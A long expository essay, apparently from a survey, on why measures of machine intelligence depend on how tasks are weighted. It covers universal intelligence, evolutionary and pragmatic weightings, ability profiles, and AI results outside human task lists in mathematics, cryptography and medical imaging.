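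Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will come arbitrarily close to the top score for some choice of reference machine. For the idle agent, they choose a machine that puts almost all the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward forever after it does anything else. Acting then risks all future reward, so no other agent can score noticeably higher than the idle one, even if the idle agent's score is low.

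Requiring that the rigged machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with only a short interpreter would exclude such machines only if the limit on length were extremely strict, and the rule would still need an ordinary machine for comparison. Leike and Hutter calculated that if the environment that punishes disobedience protects any policy with an expected reward above one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the number one in a thousand, plus a fixed overhead, and a policy such as "do nothing" takes very little space to describe.

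A poor choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. A program that predicts a sequence receives the correct answer after every guess, so the poor choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions make the right action look too dangerous, it may never try that action and so never learn that it was safe.

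Leike and Hutter mention an important exception for environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. In these environments, an agent that cares enough about the distant future eventually does as well as possible, whatever weights it started with. But a measure limited to such environments would not test the ability to avoid irreversible mistakes, which many people would consider an important part of intelligence.

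### The search for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to find a reference machine that is natural rather than rigged. Müller tried to define one mathematically, starting from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, a rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine has to read a million-bit string to imitate the rigged one.

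A random walk could supply the weights. It starts at any universal machine, which is fed random bits. Each bit may make it behave like a different machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, we could use these shares as weights. Natural machines would have high weights because other machines often turn into them.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle into a stable distribution. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each of which can turn into a slightly modified copy of itself, much as he says a computer virus does. The probability of continuing along the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least a 29% chance of never coming back.

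The walk does settle down for some smaller collections of machines, but then someone has to choose the collection. Müller also gives a more general reason for doubt: for every collection that gives stable weights, renaming the outputs produces another that works just as well. For example, a description of the particles in a box of gas could list their positions first and then their velocities, or the other way round. Changing the format amounts to renaming the states of the gas, and a state with a short name in one format may have a long name in the other. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine completely must fail. He proved this for his own method, but for other methods his argument is plausible rather than proven.

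We could also try to avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over all of them. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proved that, for sequence prediction, such averages produce exactly the same class of weightings as single universal machines do. Every average is therefore equivalent to using some particular machine. Averaging doesn't single out a neutral weighting, because we still have to choose how much weight each machine gets.

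Young considers this a partial answer to the question of natural machines. If some machines are especially suitable for prediction, we can't find them by allowing arbitrary weights over all the candidates. We would need a further reason to prefer some weights to others.

### Comparing agents without weights

Comparing agents by dominance seems to avoid weights, since an agent that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on at least one, ranks higher whatever the weights.

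Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For agent P to do better than agent Q in some environment, P must at some point act differently from Q after the same sequence of events. We can then define an environment that reproduces those events and gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like Q at that point, and 0 forever to any other. Q does better than P there, so P does not dominate Q.

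The environment in this proof is quite simple, since it only has to store a finite sequence of events and one choice. Excluding very complicated environments would therefore not help much.

This also limits an advantage of universal intelligence described earlier. The measure ranks an agent higher if it dominates another, but no agent dominates another over all computable environments. System Z, which matched X on human tasks and did far better on the rest, could only have been better on average, because X must do better in some environments.

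Dominance is still useful for a limited set of tasks, although someone has to choose the set. If one translation program makes fewer mistakes than another on every text in a collection, everyone who cares only about accuracy on those texts can agree which program is better, however they weight the texts.

The same is true of Alexander's proposal to compare two agents by an election in which environments vote. Someone has to choose the environments and the rule that determines which groups of them win, and a different rule could reverse the result.

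### What the results prove about observers

The reply that every weighting involves a choice combines three claims that need separate arguments: no weighting is unique, every weighting reflects some observer, and we should therefore use the human weighting.

The evidence is strong that no weighting is uniquely justified. Equal weights produce no ranking, program length depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter show that changing the machine can reverse the ranking. Someone may still find a convincing principle for choosing one machine, but Müller's renaming argument makes this unlikely.

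The choice of a reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, which makes it more serious than the choice of a temperature scale. Neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit is the only correct scale, but this doesn't matter when comparing two rooms, because the warmer room has the higher reading on both.

The claim that every weighting reflects an observer needs further argument. If we chose a universal machine by tossing coins, the resulting weights would depend on the machine but wouldn't express anyone's interests or abilities. We might also weight tasks by how often they arise in nature. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules rearranging themselves at random form simple computing devices more often than complex ones. If so, some rules were more common than others long before there were any observers. A person would still have to decide to use these frequencies in a measure,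 but the frequencies would not depend on that person.

To rule out such cases, critics need a philosophical premise, for example that only an observer can divide the world into tasks and goals. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) defend a view of this kind in *Open Ended Intelligence*, objecting that Legg and Hutter's definition assumes an environment that exists independently of any observer and an agent whose goals someone has already fixed. In their view, setting a goal creates a particular perspective, and a "universal goal" would be absurd because any action that served one part of it would harm another. A realist can answer that rivers and planets existed before anyone described them. The theorems don't settle this disagreement, because they all start from a given set of environments and rewards.

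Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, tries to show mathematically that complexity depends on the observer. Imagine a world with four possible states, numbered 1 to 4, and a language with two words. The word "a" is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and "b" is true in states 1, 3 and 4. To say that the world is in state 1 or 4, we have to use both words. If we add a third word with this meaning, one word is enough. In a language that has a word for every possible fact, one word is always enough, so everything is equally simple.

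Bennett treats this complete language as the absence of any interpretation, and concludes that there is no objective notion of complexity. The example does show that complexity depends on vocabulary. But a language with a word for everything is still a language, just as equal weights are still a weighting, and it is not obvious why that language should represent the world as it is.

Bennett also has to explain why simple theories work so well in practice. He argues that the best rule is the "weakest" one that fits, the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. Evolution and engineers tend to produce vocabularies in which such rules have short names, so short rules succeed, but in his view only because they are weak. He reports that in earlier experiments, choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%. But his proof that weakness is the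 best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption on the grounds that the world itself has no preferences, which is again a philosophical argument for a particular weighting.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and build their theory on this. They note that any set of weights can count as a preference for simplicity in some language, so "simplicity" becomes "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They replace it with accessibility, which depends on what information an observer already has. Giving someone the text of *Hamlet* may require sending the whole play, but a short download command is enough if they have an internet connection, and the title is enough if they know the play by heart.

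They call everything an observer has access to its "information vantage point" and recommend giving more weight to programs that are short given that information. They prove that another method can predict much better than this one only if its code already contains information about the data that the observer lacks. For prediction, this is a good answer to the problem of choosing a language, since an observer with access to a more suitable language can use it.

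The answer is less helpful for measuring intelligence, because two testers with different information would give the same environment different weights. Hutter co-wrote this paper 19 years after he and Legg called their measure "in no way anthropocentric". The two positions are compatible because the observer in the newer theory need not be human. The theory's main example of an observer is an AI program that interacts with the outside world through a computer's command line. Its weights would depend on which files and software it could access, not on what people can do or want.

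### More and less parochial weightings

Universalists can concede that no weighting is unique and still deny that all weightings are equally arbitrary. The machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are contrived. Building Trap requires knowing AIXI's first action and attaching a huge penalty to it. No one designs a programming language this way. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines unnatural and hope their results will guide the search for better ones.

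This answer is reasonable even though no one has a formal definition of "contrived", because we often make sensible judgments without one. We don't need a complete theory of good exams to say that an exam giving 99% of the marks for writing one's name in green ink would be a bad one.

The universalist can also point out that some weightings depend less on a particular observer than others. A test of knowledge about one town favours the people who live there. A test based on short programs in a general-purpose language doesn't favour any town, profession or species so directly, though it still favours whatever the language makes easy to express.

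We can make this question more precise by checking whether a ranking of agents survives a change of language. *Realism about the external world* applies the strictest version of this test to its own theory, accepting only predictions that hold for every universal machine. No ranking of agents would survive that rule, because if two agents act differently in some situation, one machine favours the first and another favours the second. To keep a ranking, we would have to require agreement only among a limited range of ordinary languages.

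We can calculate how much the weights can change before a ranking might reverse. If changing the language changes the length of every environment by at most c bits, each weight rises or falls by a factor of at most 2^c. The leading agent is certain to stay ahead if the sum of its weighted advantages in the environments where it wins is more than 2^(2c) times the same sum for its rival. In the example with R and S, R's sum is 0.0125 and S's is about 0.001, a ratio of 12.8. R is therefore certain to stay ahead if lengths change by at most one bit, which requires a ratio above 4, but not if they can change by two bits, which requires a ratio above 16.

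R's lead is therefore very fragile. Two real languages can easily need interpreters of thousands of bits, and R's lead would have to be impossibly large to be guaranteed to withstand that much change. But this is a worst case, in which every change helps the weaker agent, and ordinary languages may differ in less damaging ways. Encouragingly, Legg and Veness's results held under small changes to the language, but their test compared only a few learning programs. A better test would rank many kinds of agent using several unrelated languages and report how often the order changed.

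### Why the human weighting does not follow

Even if every weighting reflects some observer, that doesn't justify using a human one. The observer could also be an octopus, a corporation or an AI system, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one observer over another.

A defender of human weights therefore needs another argument, and the best one is that people will use the measure. A hospital buying a diagnostic system wants to know how well the system does on tasks that matter to patients. An observer-free score, if there were one, might not help it decide. This argument requires only that human weights suit the purpose, not that they are objective.

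But it supports weights based on what people value rather than what they can do, since the hospital wants the right diagnosis whether or not a doctor could have made it.

One could also argue that "intelligence" is a human word, so a measure of it has to agree to some extent with how people use the word. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged animals by how many offspring they have, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. That measure would need no human task list, but most people would say it measures something other than intelligence. However, this argument only limits what can count as a measure of intelligence. A human word can still apply to things beyond human abilities, as "heavy" applies to things no person could lift.

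There is also no single human weighting. A hospital, a bank and a school would give different weights to the same tasks, and so would two doctors in the same hospital. Someone who abandons universal intelligence because it depends on a choice of machine still has to choose whose interests count.

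## Weightings that are neither human nor purely formal

Instead of basing weights on people or program length, some researchers would base them on a kind of evolution, and others on the physical world or on the goals and surroundings of the system under test. Still others would change what the measure scores, or stop adding up the scores.

### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

If we generate environments by favouring short programs, as universal intelligence does, almost none will contain other agents. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that this is like designing an intelligence test for Mars. In their view, intelligence on Earth evolved to deal with predators, prey, rivals and partners. They defined a weighting that they named the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the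 two naturalists who proposed natural selection. They chose not to copy the surroundings of human adults or children, because such a test would be useless far beyond human intelligence.

It builds up as follows.

1. Pick a world with room for a fixed number of agents, giving shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter do.
2. Fill it with agents, also picked by program length. They all have the same body, so they differ only in behaviour.
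3. Let them act for one step. Each agent may then die, and the risk is higher the lower its average reward so far.
4. Replace the dead agents with new ones.
5. Occasionally swap the whole world for another, again picked by program length, but keep the agents. This stops them from surviving just by knowing one place well.
6. Return to step 3. After many rounds, agents that do well in company should be more common than at the start, and their new frequencies become the weights.

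A system takes the test by joining worlds populated in this way. In the original, agents only survive or disappear. They do not reproduce, inherit or mutate, although later accounts describe the rounds as generations.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest a formula for the risk of death at each step:

risk = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

R is the agent's average reward, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always gets the highest reward has a 1% risk, one that averages zero has a 6% risk, and one that always gets the lowest has an 11% risk.

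How far the result moves away from a simplicity weighting depends on where the replacements come from. In this example, the best possible agent lives 11 times as long as the worst. If replacements always come from the original weighting, selection can therefore increase the best agent's frequency relative to the worst by a factor of 11 at most. If the best agent's program is four bits longer than the worst agent's, it starts out 16 times rarer and always remains rarer.

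The definition also allows replacements to come from the updated weighting, and then the advantage compounds. An agent with a 1% risk, in a population that averages 6%, becomes about 5% more common at each step. If the average stayed the same, the agent could make up for a program 100 bits longer in roughly 1,400 steps. This works only in theory, because a simulation would almost certainly never draw such an agent.

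The Darwin–Wallace weights still depend partly on the formal starting point, because the worlds keep their simplicity weights in every round and someone has to choose one reference machine for the worlds and another for the first agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that some reference machine could in theory reproduce the Darwin–Wallace weights, at least approximately. On that view, their distribution is a way of choosing a machine with a biological justification. They also admit that no one can compute the distribution, and that the number of agents, the number of steps and the rates of death and replacement are all open choices.

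The observer in this weighting is the population of agents, since a system scores well by coping with them. The argument for including other agents at all also involves humans, because it relies partly on research in which chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at social tasks. A weighting that stresses social skill therefore favours an ability that distinguishes humans from other apes.

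### Adding other agents to a real test

As a practical substitute, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest testing a group of agents, keeping the best, and using them to populate the next, harder test. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) took a first step towards this. It used the game described earlier, in which one character leaves rewards and another leaves penalties, but let several players share the board.

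A simple program that steps towards the good character scored slightly above 0.5. Three learning programs slowly approached that score when each played alone. When all three shared the board with an agent that moved at random, none reached 0.02 in 10,000 moves. Without the random agent, and with 100,000 moves, two got close to 0.2 and the third reached about 0.1.

Scores had to fall somewhat because the players competed for the same rewards. But the main problem was that these programs keep a separate record for every arrangement they see on the board, and each additional agent multiplies the number of arrangements. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found the result encouraging because even one generation of unintelligent agents makes the test much harder, and they guessed that people would still manage. They did not test any people, though, and an agent that moves at random provides almost no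 social interaction. The drop seems to show how badly these programs handle extra objects on the board, which has little to do with social intelligence.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later wrote, in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014), that the recursion does not easily yield a definition of social intelligence or a procedure for building tests. They treat social intelligence as relative to the other agents that someone selects. Lions, for example, predict zebras' movements well but may be worse at predicting those of other animals.

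### Weights from the physical world

Chollet accepts that physics makes some problems far more common than others, so one could try to weight tasks by how often they occur. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, considers a simplicity weighting more plausible than equal weights, because physical laws and living creatures generate the problems we face. Since this is a claim about how often different problems occur, we could in principle check it by counting them.

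The difficulty is deciding what to count. If every cubic metre of the universe counts equally, nearly all the weight goes to almost empty space. If every living thing counts equally, the problems of bacteria dominate. If we count how often people meet each problem, the weighting is human again.

A physical situation also has no goal until an agent brings one. Drinking from a river, crossing it and catching fish in it are three different tasks, though the river is the same. Even a complete record of the physical world would therefore let us weight situations but not goals.

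### Goals and environments as separate inputs

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, keeps the two halves apart. His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals in environments, relative to one set of weights for the environments and another for the goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula. Without a term that restricts it to sensible time spans for each goal, it is

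Π(agent) = Σ ν(environment) × γ(goal, environment) × V(agent, environment, goal)

V is the agent's expected reward, ν is the weight of an environment, and γ is the weight of a goal in that environment, so the same goal can matter more in one environment than in another.

Suppose a town wants to buy a delivery robot and has tested two models, P and Q.

| | Share of days | P: speed | P: safety | Q: speed | Q: safety |
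|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear roads | 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If speed and safety count equally in all weather, Q leads 0.75 to 0.73. P overtakes Q when speed counts for more than 60%, and at 90% it leads 0.75 to 0.69. The town can look up how often it snows, but it can't use weather records to decide how much speed matters compared with safety.

Pragmatic general intelligence is best understood as a template. It becomes essentially Legg and Hutter's measure if the environments are weighted by program length and each has its reward built in, and a human-referenced measure if the weights come from people's interests. The formula usefully requires its user to state the weights, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular weights.

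A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the agent's success by the resources it used. This adds another weighting, because someone has to combine memory, time and energy into a single number. Dividing by resources can also favour weak systems. A system that scores 0.9 using nine units of resources ends up with 0.1, while one that scores 0.05 using a tenth of a unit ends up with 0.5.

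Goertzel also defines breadth separately from overall success. Breadth is highest when an agent's success is spread evenly over many combinations of goal and environment, and zero when all of that success comes from one. But the calculation uses the same weights, so success at a task with zero weight adds nothing to breadth.

A measure could weight tasks differently for each system, according to that system's origins. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will partly reflect the tasks and environments in which it came about. But if we tested each system only on its own tasks and environments, an octopus, a person and a chess program could all score highly, and we would learn little about how they compare.

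Barack and Jaegle (2022) accept something close to this in *Extended Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and culture, and that no single scale can compare all agents. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none can do it alone. Their argument is a good reason to state the context of a test, but it doesn't rule out comparing agents in a shared context, just as we can put two batteries in the same lamp and see which lasts longer.

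### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues propose scoring how quickly a system learns new tasks, but someone must still decide which tasks are important enough to include. The ranking can also depend on the pass mark. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy after 10 attempts and 90% after 1,000, while another needs 50 attempts for 80% but only 200 for 90%. The first adapts faster if the pass mark is 80%, and the second if it is 90%. A tester must also decide which tasks count as new, which is difficult when a model has been trained on much of the internet.

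These are reasons to specify the test carefully, but learning speed is still worth measuring. Measuring it gives a system less credit for stored answers, and a tester can replace the tasks once systems have practised them.

### A profile instead of a total

A measure can also avoid weighing abilities against one another by reporting them separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) introduces 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

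Each scale rates how much a question demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Written guidelines describe each level and give three examples. GPT-4o used these guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

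Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fit a curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

The model correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Within one scale, the result therefore no longer depends on how many easy and hard questions the test contains, which solves part of the weighting problem.

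The scales also help predict which individual questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to do this from the ratings alone and tested it on 15 language models. They report the chance that the program gives a higher estimate of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, scoring 0.79.

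These are good results, but the scales are less reliable at the top. The battery has very few good questions above level 5, and the curve is fitted on the assumption that every model fails at level 20. That assumption carries half the total weight in the fit, so ability estimates well above 5 depend heavily on it. This is a problem when measuring the strongest current systems.

### Whether the scales are human

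The scales are less closely tied to humans than most of the measures described so far. A score doesn't depend on how people or other AI systems perform, and the designers don't assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. They left out working memory and processing speed, two standard parts of human tests, because they thought these reveal little about AI systems.

But the choice of scales depends on humans in several ways. Zhou and colleagues wanted abilities relevant to a wide range of human activities and understandable to people. The underlying list draws on research on humans, as well as on other animals and AI, and the questions come mostly from benchmarks that people wrote for their own purposes. The 2025 version bases its scale for the amount of work on the time a fully competent person would need.

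These choices serve the stated aim of explaining AI systems to people, but they also mean that an ability for which we have no concept gets no scale. If such an ability helped with ordinary questions, researchers could still detect it, because a model that had it would keep succeeding where its profile predicts failure. They could then add a scale. If the ability helped only with tasks that no benchmark contains, the profile would stay the same.

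A profile also postpones some weighting decisions instead of removing them. A hospital choosing between a system with more medical knowledge and one that reasons better must still decide which matters more. But it makes that decision with its own needs in mind and can see what it is giving up.

### Comparisons that survive a change of weights

Some summaries produce a single number without weights. Hernández-Orallo lists the worst and best results across a set of tasks as alternatives to the average. In the earlier example with task families A, B and C, system X scored 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, Y scored 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and Z scored 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Y ranks first by worst result, and Y and Z tie for first by best result. The choice of tasks matters even more for these summaries than for an average, because adding one task that every system fails would reduce all the worst results to zero.

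Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to match the subject's performance and reports how far the subject gets. This prevents the simplest environments from dominating, but someone still has to choose the language that determines which environments are complex.

A more cautious approach is to report only comparisons that hold under many weightings. Z never scores below X, because it matches X in A and B and does better in C. Its lead is 0.8 times C's weight, so the two tie only if that weight is zero.

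For Y and X, write a, b and c for the weights of the three families, which add up to 1. Y's lead is then

0.7b + 0.8c − 0.2a

Y beats X whenever A has less than 7/9 of the total weight, or about 78%, even if the rest all goes to B, which helps Y least. If the rest all goes to C, Y stays ahead until A reaches 80%. Above 80%, Y loses however the rest is divided. Between 78% and 80%, the result depends on the split between B and C.

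Y and Z do equally well in C, so C's weight doesn't affect their order. Y ranks ahead of Z whenever B's weight is more than two sevenths of A's. Two people who disagree about whether strange abilities matter could therefore still agree on how to rank Y and Z. Presenting results this way shows which disagreements about weights would change a decision.

The share of weightings under which Y beats X depends on how we divide up the tasks, so counting weightings amounts to choosing another weighting. If we treat every division of the weight among A, B and C as equally likely, Y beats X in about 96% of cases. If we had listed A as ten separate families, with the same scores in each, Y would win in only about 29% of cases, because A would usually receive much more of the total weight.

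Each family's score is also an average, so it already weights the tasks in that family. X may beat Z on particular tasks in C, and over all computable environments no agent beats another under every weighting.

Someone must also have tested the systems on C. Without those results, X and Z look identical under every weighting that anyone can apply.

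## Evidence of competences that human task lists miss

System Z, which matches X on every human task and far outdoes it on the rest, is hypothetical, so critics of human task lists need real cases. They have three kinds. Machines have solved problems that people set but could not solve. They can also do some things that people can't do and had not thought to test. At least one machine has developed knowledge that no person had, but that experts could partly learn. Separately, a test can miss an ability at a task that is on the list, because the test conditions suit people better than machines.

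### Problems that people set but could not solve

The Jacobian conjecture is a decades-old claim about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v).

Some polynomial maps have no inverse. Squaring, for example, turns both 3 and −3 into 9. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, points that are close enough to each other always have different results. The Jacobian conjecture states that for polynomial maps on the complex numbers, this condition guarantees a polynomial inverse, which would mean that distant points can't share a result either.

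The spiral ramp of a car park shows why one might doubt this. At noon, any small piece of the ramp casts its own shadow on the ground, but the ramp as a whole passes over the same ground several times. According to the conjecture, no polynomial map behaves like the ramp.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample is a map on three numbers whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it gives the same result for (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Its third formula, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is short enough to check by hand, and gives 0 for the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. The other two formulas are longer, but Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,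 used proof-checking software to confirm the example on the day Alpöge announced it.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. The determinant of a map like this could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel, but each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

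Mathematicians have since explained the example using ideas they already had. We can split the polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. Three different pairs therefore have the same product. But changing a pair slightly moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, as on the ramp. The last step is to select a set of pairs of linear and quadratic polynomials that we can describe fully with three ordinary coordinates. Only one of the three types of set that Tao considers works, and he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

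No person had achieved this result, but it doesn't seem to reflect an alien kind of thinking. People also chose the problem. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for suggesting it.

The same is true of a recent result in lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a collection of results about it with several cryptographers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found the main one, a new quantum attack. A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings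 on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It exploits the algebraic structure that makes some lattice systems more efficient and runs in quasi-polynomial time.

This means the number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the steps by 2^17, or about 130,000. If the number of steps grew like 2^n instead, the same doubling would multiply it by 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

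The constants make a huge difference in practice. The panel estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards this way. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays at 256, so the slower growth does not directly apply to them. The discovery is therefore a mathematical advance that doesn't yet break anything, although the panel expects others to improve the attack soon.

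Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two earlier results of this kind. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Human cryptographers also try to break one another's schemes.

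A measure limited to tasks humans can perform would miss these abilities, but one based on tasks humans value would include them. These cases therefore count against the broadest version of the objection, that human-referenced measures hide any ability beyond our own. Mathematicians and cryptographers discovered these abilities by asking questions they wanted answered.

### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

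Critics have a stronger case with abilities that nobody had thought to look for. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The usual calculators for heart disease risk need facts such as a patient's age, sex and blood pressure, so the researchers tested whether a photograph alone would reveal them.

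On new patients from one of their two sources, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. For sex, the networks scored 0.97 on the scale Zhou and colleagues used for their predictions, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

They did much worse on some other characteristics. The score for identifying smokers was 0.71, and estimates of body-mass index were hardly better than guessing the average. A network that predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years scored 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. Only 150 patients in that test had such an event, so neither figure is very precise.

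Clinics don't need a machine to identify a patient's sex from a retinal image, because the patient's file records it. Eye specialists therefore had no reason to practise the task. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at it.

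Delavari and colleagues trained their own networks on images from patients with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease so that the networks couldn't rely on those differences. Their better network scored 0.75, well below the earlier study's 0.97, but they had only 2,071 training images, compared with 1.8 million. They also list a study with about 174,000 images that reached 0.93, and three experiments with fewer than 3,500 images that reached between 0.60 and 0.73. The patients differed between studies, but the pattern suggests that a network needs very many examples to do this well, which may be one reason people never learned to do it.

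People can learn some of what distinguishes men's retinas from women's. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes a method that uses only features people can name and measure, such as the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels. It scored 0.78 on young adults. Women's retinas had, for example, a more oval optic disc and stronger green and blue tones. These results don't prove that the networks use the same features.

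Researchers have since used such differences to ask new medical questions, so an ability that no task list included has led to tasks that people value. Delavari and colleagues found that their networks concentrated on the centre of the retina in women, and on the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, which further research would have to confirm. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, linked their marker to clinical and genetic differences between the sexes.

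### Reading a patient's race from an X-ray

The best-known example of an AI ability that surprised experts comes from radiology. Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image, according to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Other researchers had already found that AI systems diagnosed some racial groups less accurately than others, even when given only the X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues wanted to know whether the systems could recognise race directly.

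They trained standard neural networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, using patients' self-reported race. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and had enough data to study only Asian, Black and White patients. To check whether the networks relied on something obvious, they also tried to predict race from other information about the patients. The scores in the table work like those for sex, with 0.5 meaning pure guessing.

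| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray from the same collection | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray from another collection | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of the obvious explanations came close to accounting for the result. Removing the brightest parts of the images, which mostly show bone, hardly changed the networks' performance. In most cases one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. The networks still performed well after Gichoya and colleagues filtered out all but the finest detail, which left pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

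When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in every group, the score dropped to 0.75. Disease may therefore explain more of the result than the other tests suggest, although a smaller training set could also cause such a drop. They mention another team's study, which reached only 0.66 with 1,296 X-rays.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, even for patients at a different hospital. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients. So the finding from X-rays does not extend to every kind of medical image.

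Later work has found at least part of the source. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), researchers predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart. The networks focused mostly on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and flaws in the image, and accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks seem to use details that a cardiologist would ignore. Images may not be necessary, since *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

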